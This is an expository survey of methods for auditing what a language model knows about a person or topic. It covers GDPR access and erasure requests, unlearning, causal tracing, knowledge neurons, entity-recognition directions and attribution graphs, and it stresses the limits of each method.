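# Shared retrieval hubs and auditing what a language model knows about a topic

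## What it would take to audit a model's knowledge of a subject

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training on billions of pages also stores many facts in the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but no index shows where each fact is. Auditing a model's knowledge of a subject means finding out, by examining the trained model, which facts about that subject it holds.

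Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris), and call the thing the fact is about an entity. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, asked whether a model that stores such triples could serve as a database. They required the model both to store many facts and to let users retrieve them with ordinary questions. A network with 125 million parameters, small by present standards, memorised a million facts from the public database Wikidata with 95% accuracy. Retrieval was less reliable. The networks could handle a reworded query when the new wording was close to the memorised one, but otherwise needed 5 to 100 training examples of the new wording.

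Suppose a woman asks the company behind a chatbot what its model knows about her. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, phrases this as "what does the model know about human h?" and observes that most privacy tests instead measure how much personal data a model leaks overall. Staufer's test covers 200 people with Wikidata entries, half of them well known, and five properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. For each person and property, it fills eleven differently worded sentences with the true value and with 100 false ones, and compares the probability the model assigns to each. To discount lucky guesses, the score subtracts the probability that the model gives the same value for "this person". It also corrects for look-alike names, so that a French-sounding name alone does not count as knowledge of a French birthplace.

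How much a model appears to know depends heavily on the counting rule. Under Staufer's strict rule, where one failed wording disqualifies a property, Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B had memorised 38.8% of the properties of the well-known people and 22.4% of those of the others. Under a lenient rule, where one successful wording is enough, the same model's figure for the well-known group rises above 80% for every property. A model can "know" a fact in two senses: it encodes the fact if some context brings it out, and recalls it if ordinary questions do. Researchers have measured a gap between the two. Staufer suggests that the lenient rule may be the legally relevant one, since European data-protection law treats data as accessible if someone could retrieve them by reasonably foreseeable means.

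### Listing and verifying

Staufer's test needs the true answers in advance. Each of its 1,000 pairs of person and property is a small verification audit, an attempt to establish whether a model holds some specified knowledge. The woman who wrote to the company wants a listing audit, an attempt to write out everything the model knows about her, including things that neither she nor the company would think to check. The law gives her a claim to both. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person obtain confirmation of whether an organisation processes her data and, if it does, access to the data, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 15*.

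An auditor can show that a model knows a person's birthplace with one prompt that draws it out, provided controls rule out a guess from the person's name. To show that the model knows nothing else about that person, the auditor would have to rule out every other fact, under every wording and every method of extraction, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The French data-protection regulator, CNIL, likewise advises developers in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) that a quick test can show that a model has memorised training data, but an empty result does not rule memorisation out, and resistance to one kind of attack does not establish resistance to another. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of how further training can make private data recoverable again, also notes that low direct recovery implies neither that the information is gone nor that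 it is intact.

Random sampling can only partly close the gap. If an auditor draws 300 questions at random from a large pool and none of them brings out a fact, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 1% of the questions in the pool would. That bound is useful, but it covers only the questions the auditor thought to put in the pool.

Lists made by questioning a model also err by including false entries. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for it. The output included his full name and details resembling his real life, and the resulting complaint is now with Ireland's regulator. Someone compiling a list from such outputs has to separate the true entries from the invented ones, and for a private person there may be no reference work to check them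 against.

CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) concludes that, in general, a developer cannot today identify everything a model has memorised about a particular person unless that person supplies further information. It recommends querying the model with carefully chosen prompts, and it allows the developer to ask the person for prompts that she believes reveal her data. If the tests neither find memorisation nor rule it out, the developer should tell her that memorisation is not impossible. This answer is honest but not very useful. Better tests may come from PANAME, an 18-month project in which CNIL and three partners are building a shared software library for privacy testing. CNIL's *PANAME* gives the lack of a unified framework as one reason for the project.

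### Who asks, and what they want removed

Two groups have reason to want such audits. The first is people using their GDPR rights to see, correct or erase personal data, along with the regulators who enforce those rights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, held in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data about any person in its training data is insignificant, whether through queries or by extraction from the model itself. Staufer notes, however, that the Hamburg and Danish regulators contended that language models hold statistical relations between tokens, not personal data. The law may also change. In *AI: EU Member States plan “digital expropriation” of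 Europeans* (2026), the campaign group noyb published a leaked draft under which using personal data "in the context of AI" would generally be lawful. The second group is safety evaluators, who want to know whether a model holds hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about a dangerous pathogen or a weapons technology. They audit what a model knows about a field rather than a person, and missing one fact could matter far more than missing someone's birthplace.

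Both groups may then demand unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Engineers divide the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. Exact unlearning trains a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. That model is the natural standard of comparison, but for large models it usually costs too much to produce. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model's parameters, mostly without provable guarantees. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) warns that the usual checks examine a model's outputs, while residual knowledge can persist in its internal states. Staufer stresses that unlearning methods also take the forget set as given, so someone must already have worked out which facts to forget. An erasure request therefore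 calls for a listing audit before the unlearning and a verification audit after it.

### The parts of a model and the tools for examining them

If asking questions cannot finish the job, looking inside the model might. Almost all current language models are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, the vector of token *i* after layer ℓ is

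$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* comes from the layer's attention heads and *m* from its feed-forward block, or MLP. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and after the last layer a prediction head turns the vector at the end of the prompt into probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one token gives weights only to that token and the ones before it, and brings over transformed parts of their vectors. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with one pattern and, to the extent that they match, writes one fixed vector back into the stream. An auditor can therefore examine both what activates a neuron and what it writes.

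One of the four tools that recur in the experiments is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as whether the person in the prompt is a scientist. A probe's success shows that the information is present, but *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) cautions that the model may not use it.

The logit lens applies the prediction head to a vector from a middle layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training, but it only approximates what the vector contains, especially in early layers.

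Researchers use sparse autoencoders because a single neuron often reacts to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to label those directions. Different training choices give different dictionaries, so the absence of a direction for a fact does not necessarily mean the model doesn't know it.

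Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run of the model with the state from another run and measures how the output changes. Unlike the other tools on their own, it tests what the model uses. The result depends on which two runs and which output metric the experimenter chooses.

These tools can give different results for the same internal state. Cárdenas Piepereit gave three small models descriptions of everyday objects without their names and looked for the name in the resulting internal state. A similarity measure and patching together detected it in all nine combinations of model and description type. A read-out that uses the model itself to put the state into words stayed near chance, so an auditor using only that read-out would have reported that the name was absent. The patching evidence was also weak when the experiment replaced the state at just one position halfway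 through the model's layers.

### Recall in three stages

The idea that one internal component might serve many questions draws heavily on Geva and colleagues' 2023 account of recall. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", using only prompts that the model completed correctly. Earlier work with causal tracing, which restores internal states to see which ones bring back a correct answer, had already suggested that the last token of the subject's name was important. Geva and colleagues investigated what happens at that token and afterwards.

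The model first gathers the name at its last token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token is the only one in the name with access to the whole name.

Next, the early MLPs enrich the vector at that token with attributes of the subject. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to this vector and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron", "suit" and "Stark". In the intermediate and upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Cancelling the early MLPs' contributions in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%, while cancelling attention's contributions reduced it by less than 30%.

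Finally, attention heads at the end of the prompt extract the requested attribute. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the name, across a window of middle-to-upper layers, cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which carry the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35 to 45%. This effect occurred in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the end of the prompt before the subject's attributes do. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, attention in at least one layer produced a vector whose top token was the model's final answer.

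A listing audit that reads only the subject's vector could miss much of what the model knows, even though the model seems to gather its knowledge of a subject there before using any of it. In the paper's logit-lens readings of that vector, the correct answer had an average rank of about 1,000 out of some 50,000 tokens when attention extracted it. A reader of the top 50 would usually have missed the fact that the model was about to produce. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers also found an attention head whose own parameters linked the name to the answer, so some of the knowledge may join the computation only after the enriched vector is complete. These results cover only old, small models and facts that they recalled correctly, and they leave open what happens with facts that a model encodes but does not recall.

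### The hub hypothesis

Different questions about one entity may pass through the same few components or states in a model. "Shared retrieval hub" is an umbrella term for such a component or state. If hubs exist, an auditor could find the one for a given person, then read its contents to list what the model knows about that person or check whether the hub still works after unlearning.

In one sense a shared state certainly exists, and the reason is almost trivial. Take the prompts "Elvis Presley was born in" and "Elvis Presley played the". Since no token can attend to later ones, the vector at "Presley" is identical in both, whatever question follows. That tells an auditor very little. The vector contains everything the model has computed about the name so far, useful or not, and it may change as soon as other words come before the name. A hub worth having must do better on five questions:

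1. Is the component common to all questions about the entity, including questions that put the relation first, use a nickname or describe the person without naming them?
2. Is it necessary? Removing it should destroy recall of facts about the entity, and it should leave facts about other entities alone.
3. Is it sufficient? Supplying it in a prompt that lacks the name should bring the facts back.
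4. Can anyone read its content, or does it show only that some knowledge exists?
5. Does it bound the whole list, so that the model knows nothing about the entity that does not pass through it?

A listing audit requires that the answer to both of the last two questions be yes. A verification audit requires less to show that knowledge is present. To show that the knowledge is gone, the auditor must know, as in a listing audit, that the model can't retrieve it without using the hub.

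The most common experiments, removing a component and supplying it, cannot distinguish a store, which holds facts itself, from a gate, which opens access to facts held elsewhere. For example, a model might have a neuron that switches on at the last token of the name of Ida Holm, an imaginary chemist who was born in Bergen and plays the cello. Suppose the model gets her profession, birthplace and instrument wrong when researchers silence the neuron, and gets all three right when they switch it on at a meaningless placeholder. At least two mechanisms could produce these results. If the neuron is a store, the vector it writes combines directions for chemistry, Bergen and the cello, and attention later picks out the one that the question calls for. If it is a gate, it writes a single direction that stands for Ida Holm, and the weights of later layers turn that direction, together with the question,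 into an answer such as "Bergen". A real component could also do some of each.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies individual neurons in the model Qwen2.5-7B that it calls entity cells. Suppressing one impairs recall about its entity, and activating one often restores it. The paper describes these neurons as "access points", which suggests that they control access to knowledge stored elsewhere, but the two results alone would fit equally well if the neurons stored the knowledge themselves.

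The difference matters a lot for an audit, because auditors could read at least a partial list of facts from a readable store but little more than the name from a gate. It also matters for erasure. Suppose engineers delete Ida Holm's neuron, ask the three questions again and get three wrong answers. The facts are gone if the neuron was the model's only store of them, but if it was a gate, they are still in the later layers, and a prompt about a cello-playing chemist from Bergen might reach them without using her name.

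## Causal tracing: where recall of a fact can be restored

Much of the evidence that the last token of a subject's name matters comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Meng, Bau and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They disrupted the model's recall of a fact and then looked for internal states that would restore the answer, so the method tests whether a state is sufficient for recall.

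### Three runs on one prompt

GPT-2 XL completes the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the clean run, the researchers feed it the prompt and save every internal state, one vector for each token at each layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of "Space Needle". The noise obscures which landmark the sentence is about, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.

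The third run repeats the corrupted one, except that the researchers restore the vector from the clean run at one token and one layer, such as the last token of "Needle" after layer 15. The model then computes the rest as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, restoring that one vector was enough to undo some of the damage. Repeating this for every token at every layer produces a map of where restoration works.

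Two differences in probability summarise the result. If *o* is the right answer, the total effect (TE) of the noise and the indirect effect (IE) of the state at token *i* and layer ℓ are

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o), \qquad \text{IE}_{i,\ell} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{\ell}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

where *P* is the probability in the clean run, *P*<sub>*</sub> the probability in the corrupted run, and the first term of IE the probability after the repair. Meng and colleagues averaged these over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. Their appendix gives the following probabilities, from which the gains follow by subtraction:

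| Run | Probability of the right answer | Gain over the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 27.0% | 18.5 points |
| Corrupted | 8.5% | none |
| One vector restored at the subject's last token, around layer 15 | 15.0% | 6.5 points |
| Ten layers of MLP output restored at the subject's last token | 15.0% | 6.5 points |
| Ten layers of attention output restored at the prompt's last token | 16.5% | 8.0 points |

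The paper's main text gives the effect of the single vector as 8.7 points instead of 6.5. By either figure, one vector out of several hundred recovers between a third and a half of what the noise removed. When the researchers picked the best layer for each fact, the average rose to 19.5%, a gain of 11 points, so the best layer varies between facts.

The map shows two sites where recall can be restored. The late site is at the end of the prompt in the upper layers, which was expected because the prediction head takes its input there. The new finding was the early site, at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Restoring MLP outputs at the early site gained 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs gained only 1.6. Restoring the output of any single layer had almost no effect, which suggests that the useful information builds up over many layers.

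Meng and colleagues also restored a clean vector at the subject's token while holding the MLPs there at their corrupted outputs. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then no longer recovered the answer, while restoring one from a higher layer kept most of its effect. The lowest-layer vectors probably carry little more than the subject's identity, which the middle MLPs must process before the rest of the model can use it.

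### How stable the early site is

Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J and in GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in four newer models. Two of them, LLaDA and Dream, learn to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. The early peak was weaker in these two, so their recall seems to be more spread out.

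The component responsible is less certain. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the strongest effects in Qwen-based models lie in early attention layers, whereas the 2026 study found attention to be only a secondary contributor in Qwen. In a test of 100 sentences with one-token subjects, the 2025 study also found that the effect grew at the word right after the subject. That word depends on the question, so the state at that position is not shared by all questions about the subject.

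The last token of a longer name is not always decisive either. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, the model recalled who makes Windows Media Player from the word "Windows". In another, the answer to where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on the title "Madame". This looks more like a guess based on a French form of address than knowledge of the woman.

Rewording a question can also change the layer at which recall is restored. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced GPT-2 XL's recall of the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings and got layers 12, 16 and 20. These are case studies from a software demonstration. The layers fall in the same broad region, but the results give little support for naming one layer as the location of a fact.

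### Why restoring a fact does not locate its store

Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs store facts about the subject, and they tested the idea by editing. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's output matrix *W* as a memory that maps a key vector *k*, representing the subject, to a value vector. It replaces *W* with a new matrix that satisfies

$$\hat{W}k = v$$

where *v* is a value chosen to produce a new, false answer, and it disturbs the matrix's other outputs as little as possible. On average the edits worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, near the early site. That seemed to confirm that tracing had found the store.

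In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, fact by fact, whether causal tracing predicts where edits succeed. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and edited each at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

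Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other editing tasks. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. One task was to erase a fact by lowering the probability of the right answer, which is close to what someone making an erasure request wants, and tracing was almost no use for choosing where to do it.

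Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries information about a fact during a run, as tracing does, is different from finding where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what several others have written. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) suggest that having several computation paths for the same fact may also contribute to the mismatch between the two locations.

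Restoring a vector can recover a fact that the vector doesn't contain. Suppose the subject is the single token "France", and the experimenter restores its input vector before the first layer. This removes all the noise, so the model predicts "Paris" as strongly as it did originally, even though the vector contains only the name. At a higher layer, a vector that restores the answer may contain the fact, or it may still only allow later layers to retrieve it.

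Editing has a similar weakness, since a changed answer does not show that the old fact is gone. Benz and colleagues edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL so that it gave Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. In the original model, the logit lens showed no sign of South Africa until layer 39, but in the edited model "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. This is one example, but the edit seems to have overridden the usual recall rather than revised it.

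### A recipient that never learned the fact

In causal tracing, the model that receives the restored vector already stores the fact in its weights. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, object that the model's later layers may therefore complete the fact, in which case a successful patch does not show that the vector carried it.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model, Pythia-410M, the capitals of invented countries, using only statements of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model could then complete "The capital of X is" but never "- Capital of X:". Patching the vector at the end of the first prompt into the second raised accuracy from 0 to 96.3%. A vector from a prompt about a different country raised it to 95.1%, and one from a question about a currency raised it to 94.6%. There is no reason to expect these last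 two vectors to contain the right capital. They put the model into a state in which it could retrieve a capital it already knew.

Kim and colleagues ruled this out by choosing a different recipient. They trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and another copy on everything except the material about ten of those authors. This retain-only model is the kind of reference model that exact unlearning would produce. They gave it a question about one of the missing authors, replaced its vector at the last position with the fully trained model's vector from the same layer, and let it finish the computation.

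In the test, the model predicts each token of an answer given the correct preceding tokens. Without the transplanted vector, the retain-only model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly, presumably because many words in an answer follow from the question and from grammar. With the vector, it predicted 100%. The model had never been trained on these authors, so the missing information must have come from the vector.

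Success at the very last layer would mean little, because there only the prediction head remains to act on the vector. The informative result is how early success begins. Kim and colleagues define the formation–readout boundary for a prompt *x* and its correct next token *t* as

$$\ell^{\star}(x) = \min\{\ell : \tilde{M}_{k+1:L}(h_k(x)) \text{ ranks } t \text{ first for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

*h<sub>k</sub>(x)* is the fully trained model's vector at the last position after layer *k*, and the term with *M̃* is the output of the retain-only model's remaining layers when they are given that vector. The fully trained model is still forming the answer below the boundary, while the layers above it only read the answer out, which a model that never learned the fact can do equally well. The boundary lay at an intermediate layer and varied widely between inputs, so an average over many facts is a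 poor estimate for any one of them.

An auditor of a commercial model will rarely have a retain-only copy. Kim and colleagues estimate the boundary without one by applying the logit lens and taking the earliest layer from which the right token remains the top prediction. In their comparison, this matched the true boundary better than two read-outs that are more elaborate and need their own training. The method requires the auditor to already know the right answer.

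The experiment shows that a vector can carry a fact, but it used the vector at the end of the prompt, after the model has read the question. To test a subject's hub, a researcher would transplant the vector at the author's name from the fully trained model into the retain-only model, then ask several different questions. If the retain-only model answered them all, the vector would be a store. If it failed, the missing facts would probably lie in the fully trained model's later layers, as they would if the vector were a gate, although a failure could also mean that separate training had made the two models' vectors incompatible.

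### The late site gathers questions by their answers

The vector at the end of the prompt might still help an auditor if it revealed more about the subject than the answer to the current question. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, studied how these vectors are arranged, using 2,256 factual questions and four models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The questions shared 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. For each answer *a*, Rana collected the questions that a model had answered with *a* and averaged their final-position vectors. If there are *n* of these vectors, *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h<sub>n</sub>*, the average is

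$$c_a = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \cdots + h_n}{n}$$

Rana calls this average the answer centroid. He built it from questions about half of the subjects and tested it on the other half, measuring how often a new question's vector lay nearest the centroid of the answer the model then gave. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15 and later peaked at 94%. The other models showed a similar jump within one layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. The jump was much smaller for sports than for countries, cities and languages.

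Vectors for questions with the same answer converge, whatever the questions are about. When the model is asked about Aníbal Ponce's citizenship, its vector moves towards the same region as when it is asked about an Argentine town or film. Rana built Llama-3.1-8B's country, city and language centroids from one type of question and tested them on the others, and they still identified 91% of the model's answers. The vectors also follow the answer the model gives, whether or not it is correct.

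Rana then tested whether the models use this arrangement. When a model had answered a question wrongly, he shifted the vector by the difference between the centroids of the right answer and the given answer. Late in the network, this produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 4% for random shifts of the same size. Before the jump, the targeted shifts corrected at most 1% of wrong answers. Rana acknowledges that a large shift so close to the output could insert the answer directly, so he puts more weight on the finding that shifts begin to work only after the jump.

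Centroids can help a verification audit tell near misses from real gaps in knowledge, but they offer almost no advantage over the model's output probabilities. Some of the models' wrong answers were near misses, meaning the model failed the open question but chose the right option in multiple choice. In those cases, the right answer's centroid usually ranked first or second by distance at the layer of the jump. This ranking separated near misses from real gaps with a score of 0.75 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking the candidates by output probability scored 0.77 to 0.82.

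A listing audit needs a hub that brings together different questions about one subject, but the late site brings together different subjects that share an answer. Questions about Ida Holm's birthplace, profession and instrument would end in three separate regions, near other people from Bergen, other chemists and other cellists. Finding the Bergen region would not reveal which people the model places there, and finding Holm's position after one question would not reveal her other two facts. An answer that belongs only to her, such as a telephone number, would have no centroid, because Rana's method needs at least five questions with the same answer. The auditor would still have to think of every question and put it to the model, whose reply would already contain the answer.

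## Attribution and recognition features: signs that a model knows an entity

Attribution, unlike causal tracing, works backwards from the answer and estimates how much each internal part contributed to it. An auditor could run it on many questions about one person and check whether the same few parts consistently contribute the most.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried this on BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they calculated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". Let *w̄* be the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and *P*(*w*) the probability of the right answer when the experimenter fixes the activation at *w*. The score is

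$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha$$

The formula raises the neuron from zero to its normal level in small steps and adds up the change in the answer's probability at each step. The integral therefore equals *P*(*w̄*) − *P*(0), which is how much the answer's probability falls when the experimenter sets only that neuron to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 40% normally and 35% with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.05.

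Neurons that handle grammar can score highly too. To filter them out, Dai and colleagues scored neurons on several wordings of each fact and kept those that scored highly on most of them, which left about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero cut the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. The 29% is a relative change, so an answer's probability would typically fall from 40% to about 28%, and the model might well still give that answer.

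These neurons seem to belong to a fact or a relation more than to an entity, so they do not look like a shared hub. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, had 1.23 knowledge neurons in common on average, while two facts with different relations had 0.09. The neurons also barely activated on web text that mentioned the entity without the answer. However, Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the blank, where the model produces its answer, so they could not have found a component that works at the entity's name.

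### Influence without storage

A high score shows that a neuron influences the answer, but it doesn't establish that the neuron stores the fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar and found equally clear results. In BERT, one neuron scored highly for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which is not a plural word but often occurs with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use that don't amount to knowledge.

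The effects were also too small to determine what the model says. Editing the grammar neurons reversed the model's preference for the grammatical sentence in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which editing the knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, repeated the attribution on the final-layer MLP of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), using 20 factual prompts with answers as varied as Paris, Jupiter and Au, the symbol for gold. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for between 16 and 19 of the 20 prompts. If the top-scoring neurons stored facts, they should have differed from prompt to prompt.

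Silencing the top 20 neurons then raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 prompts and fell for only one. According to Balogh, these neurons push the output towards common words such as "the" and "in" whatever the question is, so silencing them lets the factual signal that attention has already delivered come through more clearly. He also copied the neurons' activations from one country's prompt into another's for five pairs of countries, but the model never switched to the first country's capital.

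The rise is surprising because silencing any single neuron with a positive score must lower the answer's probability. But silencing 20 neurons together can have a different effect from silencing each one alone, and a ranking by the absolute size of the score would also include neurons with large negative scores. Either way, an auditor who assumed that the fact was stored in the top 20 neurons would have been badly wrong.

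Balogh's experiment shows that a high attribution score does not always mean a neuron stores a fact, but its scope is narrow. He found no similar arrangement of neurons in GPT-2 Small's eleven earlier layers, and the research on recall described above points to MLPs in early and middle layers, at the subject's name. He leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons store anything, and the overlap of 0.09 suggests that they at least differ between unrelated facts. The experiment also does not settle the question for larger models.

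Removing neurons one at a time can mislead in the opposite direction, by causing an auditor to dismiss neurons that matter. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes pairs of neurons where silencing either one alone makes little difference, but silencing both significantly lowers the probability of the right answer.

### Directions for "known" and "unknown"

A model might also carry a signal that it recognises a name, separate from any facts it stores about the entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as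 unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

They then used sparse autoencoders to split the vector at the last token of each name into directions. For each direction *j* and each type of entity *t*, they calculated the share of known entities on which the direction was active, *f*<sup>known</sup>, and the corresponding share for unknown entities, *f*<sup>unknown</sup>. They wanted a direction that worked for all four types, so they ranked the directions by their worst result:

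$$s_j = \min_t \left(f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}\right)$$

The direction with the highest *s* is the "known entity" direction, and reversing the subtraction gives the "unknown entity" direction. The best candidates lay in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter version, the known direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

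To test whether the model uses these directions, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of each to the residual stream of the chat version of the model. On questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown direction raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% for all four types. Altering the weights so that no layer could write along that direction made refusals much rarer. Adding the known direction reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the unmodified model refused to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented player, but with the known direction added, it answered that he was a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

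The interventions were large, with the added vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector, though random vectors of the same length served as a control. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Part of the mechanism is that the attention heads that extract attributes attend more to the names of known entities. Adding the unknown direction reduced that attention even when the model knew the entity, and adding the known direction increased it. The directions therefore behave like a gate, but the same gate applies to entities as different as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes entity cells, neurons that are each tied to one particular entity, which would be more specific than these directions.

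The LeBron James example may be the most important one for a verification audit. Adding the unknown direction made the model refuse to say where he was born. Its weights were unchanged, so it still had every fact it had stored about him. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The example of Wilson Brown's birthday also shows that a recognition signal doesn't guarantee that the model has stored any facts about the entity.

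Reading these directions may still be better than asking the model whether it knows someone. When Ferrando and colleagues asked a model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it was biased towards answering yes, even for unknown entities. But "unknown" here means only that the model failed a few standard questions. If it got Ida Holm's birthplace and profession wrong but knew that she plays the cello, the unknown direction could still be active at her name.

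Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction that relates to the question as well as the entity. In Gemma 2B, an earlier chat model, this direction was more active at the position just before the answer when the model was about to make a mistake. It separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.73, where chance is 0.5. An auditor can use it to help judge an answer, but has to choose the question first.

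### Attribution graphs

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which extend attribution from single neurons to chains of intermediate steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, units that are mostly inactive and often stand for a recognisable concept. The one for Haiku had up to 30 million features. Swapping the features in for the MLPs gives a "replacement model".
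2. For the prompt under study, copy the original model's attention patterns into the replacement model and add correction terms wherever the two disagree, so that their outputs match exactly.
3. Draw a node for each active feature, each prompt token, each correction term and each likely output. Connect a source *s* to a target *t* with an edge of weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the source's activation and *w<sub>s→t</sub>* is the strength of the connection on this prompt.

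4. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and sacrifices about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
5. Group and label the remaining features, then suppress or activate them in the original model to see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features for Texas on the path between "Dallas" and "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An attribution graph can therefore reveal a fact other than the answer, here that Dallas is in Texas, if the model uses that fact to reach the answer. It won't reveal the many other things the model knows about Dallas.

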